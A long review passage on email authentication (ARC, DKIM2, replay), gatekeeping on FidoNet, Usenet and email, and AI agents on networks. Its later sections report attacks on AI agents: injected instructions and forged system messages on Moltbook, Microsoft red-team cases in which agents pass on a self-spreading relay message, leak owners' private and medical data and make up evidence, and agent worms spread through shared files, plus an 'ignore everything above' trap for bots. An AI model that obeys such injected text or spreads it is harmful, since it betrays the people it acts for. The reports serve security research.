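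Foster's objection still has some force, because Adams and Levine's April draft describes operators' experience without giving figures. But Blank's evidence is compatible with Adams and Levine's conclusion, because two large services can benefit from accepting each other's statements while thousands of smaller relays get little from the system. The IETF's DMARC working group took on the proposal to retire ARC on 22 April 2026, according to the document history of *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (2026).

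### Replay

DKIM signatures survive plain forwarding, which also helps spammers. A signature covers the message but not the envelope, so it stays valid no matter who receives the message or which machine delivers it.

Suppose a spammer opens an account at a mail service with a good reputation and sends one advertisement to another address he controls. The service signs it. He then sends the signed copy from his own machines to a million people. The signature is still valid and its domain matches the From field, so every copy passes DMARC. The service may limit each account to a few hundred messages a day, but that doesn't prevent this attack, known as replay, because the service handles only the first message.

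Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang point out in *DKIM2* (2025) that the recipient's address need not appear in the signed text, because people legitimately receive blind copies. A receiving server therefore can't tell from the signature whether the sender meant the message for that recipient. The server could refuse signed mail from unfamiliar machines, but it would also lose legitimate forwarded mail.

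### DKIM2: signing each hop and each change

*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) describes a single system meant to handle both replay and changes made by mailing lists. People at Fastmail, Yahoo and Google designed it, and the current version is draft 09, dated 1 November 2026.

Each system that sends a message onward signs it, along with the return and recipient addresses on the envelope. The next signer must normally belong to a domain to which the previous one sent the message. The signatures form a chain of custody, a record of who handled the message and where each handler sent it. Usenet's Path line had no such signatures. A relay that edits the message must also add a recipe, which gives instructions for undoing the edit.

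#### One message through a mailing list

Ann posts a short message to the gardening list, and the list sends it to Ben at university.example.

| | As the firm sends it | As the list sends it |
|---|---|---|
| From | ann@firm.example | ann@firm.example |
| Subject | Pruning | [Roses] Pruning |
| Body, line 1 | Prune in late winter. | Prune in late winter. |
| Body, line 2 | Ann | Ann |
| Body, line 3 | | To unsubscribe, write to leave@lists.example. |

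The firm's server adds two fields. They appear here with the addresses decoded and the hashes and signatures shortened:

```
Message-Instance: m=1; h=sha256:Qk9z...:a1Rt...
DKIM2-Signature: i=1; m=1; t=1793900000;
  mf=<ann@firm.example>; rt=<roses@lists.example>;
  d=firm.example; s=nov2026:rsa-sha256:Zt8w...
```

The first field contains a hash of the header and a hash of the body. In the second, `mf` is the return address, `rt` is the recipient, `d` is the signing domain and `t` is the time in seconds since the start of 1970. The signature at the end covers both fields.

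The list makes its changes and adds two more fields:

```
Message-Instance: m=2; h=sha256:7mLe...:Xc4P...; r=(recipe)
DKIM2-Signature: i=2; m=2; t=1793900012;
  mf=<bounces@lists.example>; rt=<ben@university.example>;
  d=lists.example; f=exploded; s=key1:rsa-sha256:Hy2b...
```

The flag `exploded` means that the list is sending the message to more than one address. The recipe, which the list encodes before putting it in the `r` tag, is:

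```
{"h": {"subject": [{"d": ["Pruning"]}]},
 "b": [{"c": [1, 2]}]}
```

The `h` part restores the old subject. The `b` part copies lines 1 and 2 of the body and leaves out the footer. A real list would probably also add its own header fields, which the recipe would have to remove.

The university's server can now check the whole route:

1. It compares the envelope it received with the list's signature. The return address and Ben's address both match.
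2. It gets the list's public key from the DNS, checks the list's signature, and checks the hashes of the message as it arrived.
3. It checks that the two hops connect. The firm sent the message to an address at lists.example, and the list's return address is at the same domain.
4. It applies the recipe, hashes the restored message and compares the result with the hashes in the firm's Message-Instance field.
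5. It checks the firm's signature and confirms that firm.example matches the From field.

If every check succeeds, the server has verified that Ann's firm sent the original to the list and that the list added only the tag and the footer. The list does not have to replace Ann's address with its own.

If the list had secretly changed "late winter" to "midsummer", the restored text would not match the firm's hash. The list could declare the change in its recipe, but the university would then know who made it. A relay can also remove all the DKIM2 fields and start a new chain, but it must then be able to sign for the domain in the From field. A list without the firm's key would have to put its own address there.

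A message can pass the check even if the declared changes are harmful. If the list had added a link to a fraudulent website and declared it, every signature would still be valid. The university could run its spam filter on the message as it was before and after the list's changes, and treat the list as the likely source of trouble if only the changed version looked like spam. With ARC, it would have had only the changed version.

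#### What happens to a replayed message

Suppose a spammer gets Ben's copy and sends it unchanged to a million other people. The latest signature names Ben's address, so the other recipients' servers can detect that nobody signed the message for delivery to them. The check also fails if any signature is more than 14 days old.

The spammer can still pose as a relay by sending the original to an address at his own domain, then signing each copy as though he were forwarding it. If he leaves out the `exploded` flag, a large mail service can notice that it is getting many copies of one original by the same kind of indirect route. If he includes the flag, his signature identifies his domain as the one that made the copies.

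This makes replay easier to detect and to attribute to the right domain, but not impossible. When a critic wanted to track envelope addresses without recording changes, Gondwana (2025) replied that bad actors could still obtain a copy of a message and send it to large services as if they were a relay. Receivers will still need to judge the domains in a chain.

The chain also helps with error notices, which servers send when they accept a message and later find they can't deliver it. At present, these notices can go to strangers whose addresses a spammer has forged. Under DKIM2, the server sends the notice to the previous relay, which can pass it further back. The server can check that the return address belongs to the domain that handed over the message, so it can safely take longer to decide whether to keep the message.

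### Objections to DKIM2

The strongest complaints are about the recipes. Vittorio Moccia of the Italian company ITB.it wants to make them optional. His *A Deployment Profile for DKIM2 via Milter Interface* (2026) proposes a compulsory core with the chain of custody and a record of header changes, and an optional extension for undoing changes to the body.

Moccia's main argument is about who would have to install the system. Operators added SPF, DKIM and DMARC to existing mail servers through a milter, an add-on filter that examines messages. But he argues that a filter that writes recipes has to keep a record of what each message looked like when it arrived, often in storage shared by several machines. Universities and small providers may handle a lot of mail but have few engineers to make these changes. The filter also has to process instructions written by strangers, which gives attackers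 another piece of software to exploit.

He also doubts that the relays that change messages most will write useful recipes. Security gateways remove attachments and replace links, and the draft lets them use a "null recipe" to declare that nobody can restore the earlier body. Everyone would then have to support a mechanism that works only when every relay cooperates. Finally, he objects on privacy grounds that if a gateway removes confidential text and records how to restore it, the recipe still contains that text.

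John Levine, who with Adams wrote the proposal to retire ARC, answered these points on the working group's mailing list (reproduced in Moccia, 2026, *New I-D*). He said that people with long experience of milters saw no problem in building DKIM2 that way. He found the privacy argument implausible, because the recipient would get the message anyway, and suggested that anyone with legal worries consult a lawyer. He wrote that a chain without recipes was "exactly what ARC was supposed to do", and that experience had shown it didn't work.

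Moccia replied that ARC had not tied its signatures to the envelope, so its failure was no evidence against his core. He is right about replay, because the envelope addresses expose a copied message. But Levine has the better argument about mailing lists, since those addresses do not help with Ann's footer. With the core alone, Ben's university would learn that the list had changed the body but not how. It would still have to decide whether to trust the list, the same decision that held ARC back.

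Levine's answer on privacy is weaker when a gateway removes something to keep it from the recipient. A null recipe avoids disclosing the removed body text, but the message then can't pass the full check. Clayton and colleagues expect a gateway to use null recipes mainly when it has a contract with the next recipient, who can decide to trust the gateway without the missing text.

The work needed to build DKIM2 is harder to judge. Levine (2025), in an exchange with another engineer, Murray Kucherawy, accepted that DKIM2 needed more than a simple mail filter (milter), which cannot split one message into separate copies. Levine thought this was harder but "not that much harder in most mail systems". The designers have since allowed one signed copy to name several recipients, which suits the way companies use email. Crocker complained that the working group had not properly discussed the drawbacks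 of allowing this.

Forwarders that have not upgraded also break DKIM2. The university server in the first example changes the recipient on the envelope without adding a signature, so the address no longer matches the firm's signature and DKIM2 fails, although ordinary DKIM would have survived. Gondwana and colleagues suggest that mail services track which addresses forward to their users and make exceptions until more forwarders have upgraded. For some years, receivers would therefore have to guess whether a broken chain came from an attacker or an old server.

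### Where DKIM2 stands

DKIM2 is an official document of the IETF's DKIM working group, which intends it to become a standard, but the IETF has not approved it. Moccia reports that engineers have shown prototypes at an IETF event. *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026) is the start of a companion guide for operators. Moccia's alternative had reached its eighth version by August 2026 but was still a personal proposal.

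The design is still changing. The seventh and eighth revisions removed flags that let a sender ask relays not to modify or multiply a message, and reworked how signers combine several algorithms. Draft 09 added a DNS record that lets a domain's owner stop subdomains from vouching for mail in the main domain's name. Subdomains can do this by default because many companies already let contractors sign through them. Clayton and colleagues call this permissive default unfortunate for a security control, but they saw no other workable way to avoid disrupting existing mail.

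## Can an open network defend itself without gatekeepers?

A mail service can learn which domains handled a message from a complete DKIM2 chain, but somebody still has to decide which domains to reject. On FidoNet, Usenet and email, people disagreed about who should have that power, and some thought nobody should.

Some argue that people answer for their conduct only if somebody can exclude them. According to the policy FidoNet adopted in 1989, the network would "quickly fall apart of its own weight" without structure and control. Crocker's point about small, closed communities is a milder version of this argument. Others argue that gatekeepers end the openness that made the network worth joining. Randy Bush's *FidoNet* reports that Tom Jennings had intended a "cooperative anarchism" that would give the public cheap access to electronic mail.

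Gatekeeping also takes work, and the people who ask for it don't always keep it up. When Crocker was at the Rand Corporation, a research institute, in the late 1970s, a special office vetted every document that left the building. Management wanted the same check on email, but the programmers persuaded them to take a copy of each outgoing message instead of holding messages back. Within a few days somebody had switched the copying off, and Crocker never saw it on again.

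### Who chose FidoNet's coordinators

Under Policy 4, zone coordinators appointed the regional coordinators, who appointed the coordinators of local networks. The regional coordinators, in turn, elected the zone coordinator. Members of a local network could elect a coordinator, and the regional coordinator would normally accept the winner but did not have to. Only coordinators could vote on a new policy, and only if a majority of the regional coordinators had asked for a vote. Local coordinators were supposed to consult their members before voting. The coordinators of a zone could impeach the zone coordinator in a ballot run by someone the zone coordinator chose.

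Ordinary operators therefore had no vote on the rules or on what counted as "excessively annoying". The policy defended the vague wording on the grounds that coordinators needed freedom to respond to a changing community.

The way the coordinators adopted the policy angered people as much as its contents did. In April 1989 an article in the network's newsletter, FidoNews (1989), announced that the coordinators would use the draft's voting procedure to vote on the draft itself. Mike Riddle, who helped run a board in Omaha, objected in FidoNews (1990) that they had ignored the procedure in the previous policy. He wrote that his complaint had nothing to do with whether the changes were wise.

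A rival authority, the International FidoNet Association, had just failed. Operators had formed it in 1986 to promote the technology and publish the newsletter. In 1989 some of its members tried to put it in control of the whole network, and the question went to every operator. Of 5,010 eligible voters, 1,417 voted in favour and 480 against. The association's board had required yes votes from half of all listed systems, so the proposal failed with 75 percent of the votes cast but only 28 percent of the electorate. The association dissolved. By contrast, a new policy needed only a majority of the votes that coordinators cast.

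Riddle feared that the coordinators would now rule unchecked, while Bush thought the association had attracted the less constructive politicians in FidoNet. Most operators had not voted for either side, which one of them attributed to indifference.

Riddle traced the coordinators' power to the nodelist, since other systems could not route mail to an unlisted board and some refused its calls. He still wanted coordinators, because somebody had to prevent two systems from using the same address. He thought many coordinators, perhaps most, were good people, but he wanted operators to be able to replace one they no longer trusted, even one who had broken no rule. In the November 1990 FidoNews, another operator, Arturo Batista, demanded that all operators elect their coordinators at regular intervals. By his count, fewer than 1 percent of operators were making policy for 8,000 others.

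According to Bush, regional coordinators on several continents tried to impose serious social control in 1989 and 1990, and failed. Operators could still call one another directly even if a coordinator objected, and they debated the matter openly in echomail. A fair number of coordinators had to resign, and the rest became more passive.

### Why rival networks appeared

Unhappy operators could also leave. FidoNet's software worked just as well with a different nodelist, so a group could start a network by publishing its own. Ralph Merritt compiled a list of more than two dozen such networks for the November 1990 newsletter.

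Sunir Shah, a former operator, recalls in MeatballWiki's *FidoNet* that people who disliked FidoNet's "PoliceForce" mentality created AlterNet. Shah gives no source, and remembers local operators electing their coordinators, which Policy 4 did not guarantee. Riddle, writing at the time, also blamed "perceived abuses" by coordinators for the new networks.

Others had been unable to join FidoNet. Joe Lindstrom, who ran a board in Calgary, wrote in January 1990 that many members of his local branch of a rival called The Network were "undesirable" boards that the city's FidoNet operators had wanted nothing to do with. Six or seven of the 25 or so boards he supplied could not join FidoNet because they had no line to receive calls on during its compulsory mail hour. Operators who used the WWIV or VBBS bulletin-board programs also remember hostility from FidoNet. A former operator who signed a mailing-list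 post "The other Bob" (2009) claimed that VirtualNET would never have reached 1,500 systems if his contact at FidoNet had been more welcoming.

But many networks probably began for friendlier reasons. Merritt's list includes TrekNet, HobbyNet, a gaming network, and HAMLINK, whose name suggests amateur radio. Operators could also belong to more than one network. Steven Shapiro of Austin belonged to four to reach other operators in his city. He combined their nodelists and counted just over 8,000 systems, about a quarter of them outside FidoNet, but only a little over 4,000 operators.

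The dates also suggest that Policy 4 was not the original cause. A March proposal in FidoNews (1989) mentioned a "recent proliferation of alternative networks" three months before the policy took effect. Quarrels over control may have produced some of these networks, but the evidence comes mainly from people who took part in them.

Sometimes a region wanted more control over its own affairs without leaving FidoNet. In June 1989 a writer in FidoNews (1989) criticised European operators for wanting autonomy and charging a compulsory fee, and suggested they either leave or work for a policy that gave each zone more latitude. Two weeks later a European replied in FidoNews (1989) that the operators wanted to govern their own zone but remain under the overall policy.

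FidoNet's coordinators responded to the rivals with a policy on gateways, which took effect in November 1990. The policy treated each outside network as a single FidoNet system with one responsible person, and allowed FidoNet to refuse a gateway "for any reason". Messages could no longer carry outside addresses in their Origin, SEEN-BY or PATH lines. Matt Whelan, the international coordinator, compared this to asking guests to follow the house rules.

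Lindstrom had argued against an earlier draft, saying that cooperation already worked. The operator of The Network's gateway put his own FidoNet address on outgoing messages and had removed users who misbehaved in FidoNet conferences. Lindstrom himself had twice removed users at the request of conference moderators. He wrote that the draft was already forcing operators to choose sides because the gateway's operator had told members to give up either their FidoNet addresses or their supply of FidoNet mail by 15 January.

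FidoNet kept growing despite these quarrels. It had about 4,000 systems at the end of 1988, 9,000 two years later and 16,000 at the end of 1992. The number peaked at around 39,000 in the mid-1990s, then fell as cheap internet access meant people no longer needed FidoNet to save money on long-distance calls.

### Usenet's backbone and the alt newsgroups

In the mid-1980s a few large sites carried most of Usenet's long-distance traffic, and their administrators strongly influenced which newsgroups existed. People called these administrators the Backbone Cabal. In 1987 Brian Reid and John Gilmore started alt.*, a family of newsgroups outside the cabal's control.

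Living Internet's *Alt Hierarchy History* reproduces Reid's account of what followed. Users voted for a newsgroup called soc.sex, but Gene Spafford refused to create it. On 3 April 1988 Reid created alt.sex instead and wrote to tell the backbone administrators. He added that since alt.drugs already existed, it was "artistically necessary" to create alt.rock-n-roll, and he created that too.

The backbone could not prevent this, because calls were getting cheaper and many sites now exchanged articles over the internet. Articles could bypass the cabal's machines, just as FidoNet calls could bypass a hostile coordinator. The cabal soon disappeared, partly because of alt.*. Usenet became more open, but when spam arrived in the 1990s, it no longer had a small group who could act for the whole network.

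David Stodolsky tried to create a new authority over cancels across Usenet by setting up a mailing list, Judges-L. Skirvin reports that the rest of the world "didn't exactly want him to be Emperor", and the list dissolved after a short quarrel.

### Moderated newsgroups and free.*

Usenet also had gatekeepers for individual newsgroups. When somebody posts to a moderated newsgroup, the server emails the article to a moderator instead of publishing it. A moderator who accepts the article posts it with an Approved line in the header. Skirvin's guide to cancels, for instance, went to the moderated newsgroup news.answers with the line `Approved: news-answers-request@mit.edu`.

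Moderation can keep out spam before anyone has to delete it, and readers who dislike a moderator can start another newsgroup. But the moderator has to read every post before it appears, which delays discussion, and a forger can type an Approved line too. Some moderators therefore signed their approvals. Skirvin's article also has a signature made with PGPMoose, a program that let others check whether an approval was genuine.

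The free.* newsgroups of 1998, whose users had quarrelled with the cancellers, operated under the rule "no control, no cancels, no rmgroups" (an rmgroup is a message that removes a newsgroup). Authors could not even cancel their own articles, as Skirvin noted in a revision of the guide that August. The founders gave up a useful function so that nobody could abuse it. They still could not bind server operators, who remained free to filter the newsgroups or not carry them.

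Some Usenet operators had let anyone read and post through their servers, partly to help articles spread. But most attacks with forged cancels came through such servers, and by the late 1990s operators were shutting most of these servers down. Skirvin wrote that people generally considered this a good thing, though a few would miss the old system and were looking for safe ways to keep it. No central authority ordered the closures, but the effect on newcomers was similar, because posting now usually required an account that its provider could take away.

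### Google leaves Usenet

Google Groups restored some of that openness by letting anyone with a Google account post. Spammers used it heavily, many servers blocked it, and in February 2024 Google stopped exchanging articles with Usenet.

Old Usenet articles can still be read. *NetNews/Mailing List Gateway Policy* (McIntosh, 1997), which described how to connect mailing lists to newsgroups, now appears on Google's site under a notice that Google Groups "no longer supports new Usenet posts or subscriptions".

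Google said it left because Usenet was declining in popularity and was used for file sharing and spam. The blocks are also on record, but it is only an assumption that they drove Google out, or that spam was the main reason it left. A company that wanted to keep the service could have limited how much new accounts posted.

Usenet carried on among the remaining servers. Little changed for operators who had already blocked Google, while the others stopped receiving both its spam and its genuine articles. The server whose operator counted Google's articles in 2023 was offered about 17,000 text articles in a day from elsewhere. That is a rough measure of what was left, and some of those articles may also have been spam. Even allowing for the different years, it is a tiny fraction of the 74 million posts a day that Bellovin had cited, which fits Google's remark about file sharing.

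### Email and the large providers

No coordinator can remove a domain from email, but a few companies have nearly that power because they run so many people's mailboxes. Liu and colleagues' study of forwarding partly measures how many organisations depend on them. It found that more than 12 percent of popular domains were open to one kind of attack, and these domains had authorised the shared servers of just six providers. The full share of domains that use large providers is probably higher, because the study counted only those open to that attack. It also counted domains, not mailboxes or messages.

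A large provider hosts so many people's mailboxes that it can set rules others have to follow. The evidence that its decisions hurt honest small operators is thin. One reader of Berezin's article had trouble reaching Gmail and Hotmail, but one case cannot show how often a well-run small server loses mail. The refusals that Hager and Petrlic studied came from faults in the DNS.

Spam is one plausible reason for the concentration. Gmail had stopped far more of Storm's pharmacy spam than a university's commercial filter did, so an organisation that moved its mail to Gmail could expect less spam without hiring anyone.

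Cost is another explanation. Anyone who runs a mail server now has to maintain SPF, DKIM and DMARC records and read reports, and may soon have to add DKIM2. Spam creates some of this work, so the two explanations overlap. But even without spam, a small firm would probably save money by renting mailboxes, since the provider would handle the storage, backups and repairs.

The third explanation is convenience. Jack Haverty, an early internet engineer, asked in August 2026 why open systems had given way to separate services for chat, calls and conferences that cannot exchange messages. He suggested market competition, a lack of government rules, and researchers' failure to make their inventions simple to use. He also wondered whether networks might be more valuable when companies keep their users captive. He did not list spam, and if companies also came to dominate services that had little of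 it, spam can't be the only cause. In the same discussion, Carpenter (2026) predicted in *deterioration of email* that AI agents would create far worse problems of trust and identity than email had.

### An AI agent's own mail server

In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier published two emails from senders that described themselves as AI agents. One, signed Tenner, said it was an instance of Anthropic's Claude with a rented server, a digital wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to raise that to $10. Its rules forbade it to borrow its operator's identity, forge documents, or claim to be human if somebody sincerely asked.

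Tenner described how it had made its own mail identity without a registered domain, a bank card or a telephone number:

1. It used sslip.io, a service that provides a domain name for any numeric internet address.
2. It ran a mail server under that name. A domain normally publishes a DNS record naming its mail server, but if there is no such record, other servers deliver to the machine at the domain's own address.
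3. It sent seven messages, and the recipients' servers accepted six. It named Google and Proton Mail as services that accepted its mail.

A small hosting company's server refused the seventh because it had looked up the sending machine's numeric address in the DNS and found no name for it. Normally only the owner of a block of addresses can have such a name published, so Tenner could not fix the problem from its rented machine. Tenner concluded that its mail got through only because the large providers were lenient.

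This is the opposite of the usual complaint that large providers shut out small servers. A large provider may be able to accept a doubtful message and judge it later with other evidence, while a small operator relies on a simple test on arrival. But seven messages are too few to establish a pattern, and a server that accepts a message may still put it in the spam folder. The other agent, by contrast, reported that most mail providers would not accept mail from its server's address, so it had written to Schneier through another service. Schneier had not established that either agent worked alone. When a reader suggested that a person might be pretending to be an AI, Schneier answered "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI writing.

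Tenner also wrote that identity checks never stopped it in twenty hours. It ran into puzzles meant to exclude programs, bad reputations attached to its internet address, minimum account ages, and delays before payments cleared. It said it announced in every post that it was an AI, but sites treated it just like a program that hid this, which gave agents a reason to hide that they were AIs.

The second agent had examined Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites that exchange posts much as Usenet servers do. Of the 477 sites that responded, 257 required newcomers to apply for an account, so if the counts are right, more than half of them had chosen to act as gatekeepers. Eight sites had put instructions for AI programs in their application forms. The largest of the eight told bots to ignore everything above and give the answer to 24+24, so that an AI that obeyed would reveal itself.

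### What each network gave up

FidoNet's members accepted coordinators and compulsory rules in return for a list of working systems and somebody to hear complaints. They could still call each other directly and start new networks, which limited the coordinators' power. Usenet lost its backbone early and most of its open servers later. Its moderated newsgroups delayed posts to protect readers from spam, and the free.* groups gave up cancels to prevent censorship. Large email providers gave users better filters but gained power over whose mail arrives.

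Researchers could do more to separate the effects of spam from other causes of decline. On FidoNet, they could compare when each region lost systems with when internet access became cheap there. On Usenet, they could compare moderated and unmoderated newsgroups on the same subjects. If spam drove people away, the moderated groups should have kept their readers longer, provided the moderators stayed active. If both lost readers at the same rate, web forums and social media would be the more likely cause.

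For email, DNS records show when an organisation moved its mail to a large provider. Researchers could check whether such moves followed a rise in spam, a blocklisting or a price cut, and ask administrators why they moved. To test whether large providers refuse legitimate mail from small operators, researchers could set up new, correctly configured servers and have volunteers send ordinary emails through them and through Gmail. They could then compare what share from each reached the inbox.

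## What has been observed when AI agents message one another

The two agents that wrote to Schneier were using networks built for people. In 2026 researchers could also study networks in which agents wrote most of the messages for other agents to read. On real platforms, researchers could count people's attempts to manipulate agents but could seldom see whether the agents complied. Experiments let them observe how agents responded, though only to attacks the researchers had staged.

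### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes. People set up the agents, often with OpenClaw, a program for running a personal assistant. The owner writes files that give the agent a personality and rules for posting, and the agent visits the site by itself. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta acquired Moltbook in March.

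On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site's web pages contained a key to the database. Such a key is harmless if the database checks what each visitor may see, but nobody had switched those checks on. The founder had said publicly that AI wrote all the code. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing limited how many agents one person could register, and people could easily pose as agents and post.

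The database also contained every agent's login key, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which included keys to OpenAI accounts. Anyone with an agent's login key could post as that agent. The researchers showed that they could alter existing posts by changing the text of one. Moltbook fixed the last security flaw about three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

The flaw therefore made it possible to forge the origin of posts on Moltbook, a deployed system, although Wiz does not report that anyone did so. Such forgeries would have been harder to spot than those on Usenet, where a suspicious reader could at least look for oddities in the Path header. A forger on Moltbook could have used an agent's real key or rewritten its post in the database, leaving readers nothing to check.

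#### Spam and injected instructions

To measure what people were posting, the security company 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts made between 28 January and 13 February (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). A language model sorted the posts, and specialists checked about 400 of its decisions.

| Category | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Benign | 81.72% |
| Toxic (insults, harassment) | 3.70% |
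| Manipulative (pressure, false authority, false urgency) | 12.88% |
| Malicious (scams, theft of keys, harmful commands) | 1.48% |
| Harmful, but not sorted further | 0.22% |

Most of the 18.28 percent of posts counted as harmful are in the manipulative category, which 10a Labs warns may be too broad. The count of 3,378 malicious posts is more reliable because a security specialist reviewed those posts separately.

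Much of the spam came from very few people. On 31 January two accounts, probably run by one person, posted 7,179 times, about 3 percent of all posts in the study. They made 4,999 of those posts in one minute. That many separate copies would have scored 4,999 on the Usenet volunteers' index, which had a threshold of 20. A few days later Moltbook introduced a puzzle for posters, but a language model can solve it.

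In 1,884 posts in this flood, a friendly greeting came with a forged system message telling agents to vote for posts and follow accounts. Another poster invited agents to join a "hospital" by running a command that would download and run a program from a stranger's server. Another offered free use of a Claude model through a server whose owner could have read everything the agents sent. The Usenet attackers who put shell code in the Control field had needed software that handled it carelessly, but on Moltbook a poster could ask an agent to run the code.

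*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days. It classed 31.9 percent of the attacks as social engineering, which means winning the target's cooperation with a false story, and 3.7 percent as prompt injection. Hostile posts drew six times as much engagement as normal ones, but this does not show that agents obeyed them, since a comment may be a warning or more spam.

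Malicious text seems to have been much more common on Moltbook than on the web in general. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injected instructions, about one per 78,000 addresses. On Moltbook, about one post in 68 was malicious. The Moltbook count includes ordinary scams, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the gap is very large. The paper also found that most hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, came from projects coordinating their own agents. Whether a hidden instruction is an attack therefore depends on who wrote it and whether that person has authority over the agent.

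None of these figures shows how many agents obeyed. 10a Labs measured only what agents were exposed to. It also cites an estimate that people may have influenced most of the active accounts, so even a post that appears to show an agent obeying could have been written by a person.

### Microsoft's attack on its own network

Microsoft researchers could see more because they attacked a platform inside their own company. *Red-teaming a network of agents* (Microsoft Research, 2026) describes more than 100 agents, each acting for a person and running GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a version of GPT-5. A timer woke each agent every few minutes. The agents could post in a forum, message each other privately, trade goods and send money. They had weeks of past conversations, and reputations based on one another's votes. The platform was live, but it was sealed off and the researchers staged the attacks, so the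 setting falls between a laboratory and a deployed system.

In one test, an agent received a forged message describing a relay game, with instructions to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send it back, choose another agent from the directory and pass the instructions on. All six agents in the test group obeyed. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The loop used over 100 language model calls, at the owners' expense. A Usenet server would have stopped it by refusing an article it had already received, but the agents evidently did not check for repeats.

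In a second test, the attacker got a trusted agent to post a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then prompted a few others to vote and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some agents made up supporting evidence. One agent called the discussion "a vibes-based witch hunt", and its comment received more votes against than for.

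The warning came from the trusted agent's account, so its origin was not strictly forged. It was more like mail from a hijacked mailbox, because the agent's owner had neither written nor approved it. It would have passed a check of the sender, and the agent's good record made the lie more convincing. The volume of comments was also a problem, as it is with spam.

The researchers then tested how agents verify each other's claims. They registered three agents with official-sounding names. All three wrote to each target about an invented audit, and each named the other two as able to confirm it. One target received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had been writing to and summaries of those private conversations. Another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Like lookalike domains, the accounts were genuine but had misleading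 names, and agents that asked for confirmation were asking the attacker. Some agents refused, and one pointed out that several accounts making the same claim doesn't prove they have any authority.

In the last attack, the attacker told a go-between agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about that agent's setup and report back. The go-between wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the message, and over five messages the target disclosed its owner's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, emergency contact and arrangements for a disability. Nothing the target received mentioned the attacker. A Usenet relay leaves the author's text unchanged, but an agent that rewrites a request appears to be the request's original author.

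A few agents became more cautious during the tests. One began posting warnings about suspicious content, although it had been instructed only to protect its owner's private data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the most popular posts. Other agents later repeated its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. The forum could therefore spread caution as well as the false warning. The researchers do not report how much the attacks' success rate fell.

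All of these observations are case studies, reported without rates or a breakdown by model. Some of the failures may have come from older models. In an earlier Microsoft Research experiment with a simulated marketplace, GPT-4o and two small models were very vulnerable to injected instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune.

### Messages that copy themselves

The relay game belongs to a line of research that began in 2024. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) names two early demonstrations, Morris II and Prompt Infection, both of which showed forged commands spreading in the laboratory. Morris II targeted email assistants that store incoming mail and consult it when writing replies, so a malicious email could make the assistant copy it into outgoing ones. In Prompt Infection, the instructions passed directly from one language model to another.

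#### Persuasion from agent to agent

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would adopt an idea from another agent and pass it on. In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them had secret instructions to win the others over to a cause. The researchers had a language model rewrite these instructions over many rounds, keeping the versions that spread best. Harmless causes, such as the welfare of whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The cause of AI supremacy over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

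In the second experiment, agents met in pairs and afterwards forgot the conversation, keeping only their files. The message told them to do something, such as advertise a cryptocurrency, delete files or run an unknown program, and to pass the message on. If an infected agent passes it on at each meeting with probability *p* and meets *m* others, then

average number of new infections = p × m

The message spreads through a large network if this number is above one, so *m* must be greater than 1/p. Agents that had copied the message into their standing instructions infected the other agent in 55 percent of meetings, so two meetings each would be enough. For agents that had saved it in another file, the rate was 17 percent, so they would need six meetings each.

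Newer or stronger models were not always safer. GPT-5.4 had resisted AI supremacy, but it was about as susceptible to these commands as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the message even when the researchers put it in the agent's own instructions, and warned the other agent instead.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune. Some warned agents even got infected ones to delete the message. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on. In a simulated social network like Moltbook, the researchers' usual method produced no message that kept spreading. Only a program that overwrote an agent's instructions when the agent ran it had moderate success there. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts at self-spreading messages but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

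Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore consider the threat real but limited for now. They developed their messages mainly on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so messages made for other models might spread better. Their agents also began with almost empty files and could talk for ten or more turns, which may have let the messages spread more easily than they would in practice.

#### Infection through shared files

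A month later, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reported wider spread among assistants that could not message each other at all. They worked for different people, who exchanged reports, code and other files. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker hid instructions in one file, and a user asked an assistant to read it.
2. The assistant saved the attacker's goal in its memory, together with an instruction to send any file it wrote to an outside service.
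3. The user later asked for an unrelated document. The assistant wrote the goal into it and sent it to the service, which belonged to the attacker and added a fresh copy of the full instructions.
4. Another user's assistant read the document, and the cycle began again.

The goals ranged from preferring a brand of drink to repeatedly running the attacker's software. The researchers tested four models in 36 simulated settings, such as customer support and household planning, with 3 to 12 assistants in each. They ran every setting twice with each model.

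| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs that infected at least one assistant | Runs that reached a second in the chain | Runs that reached a fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

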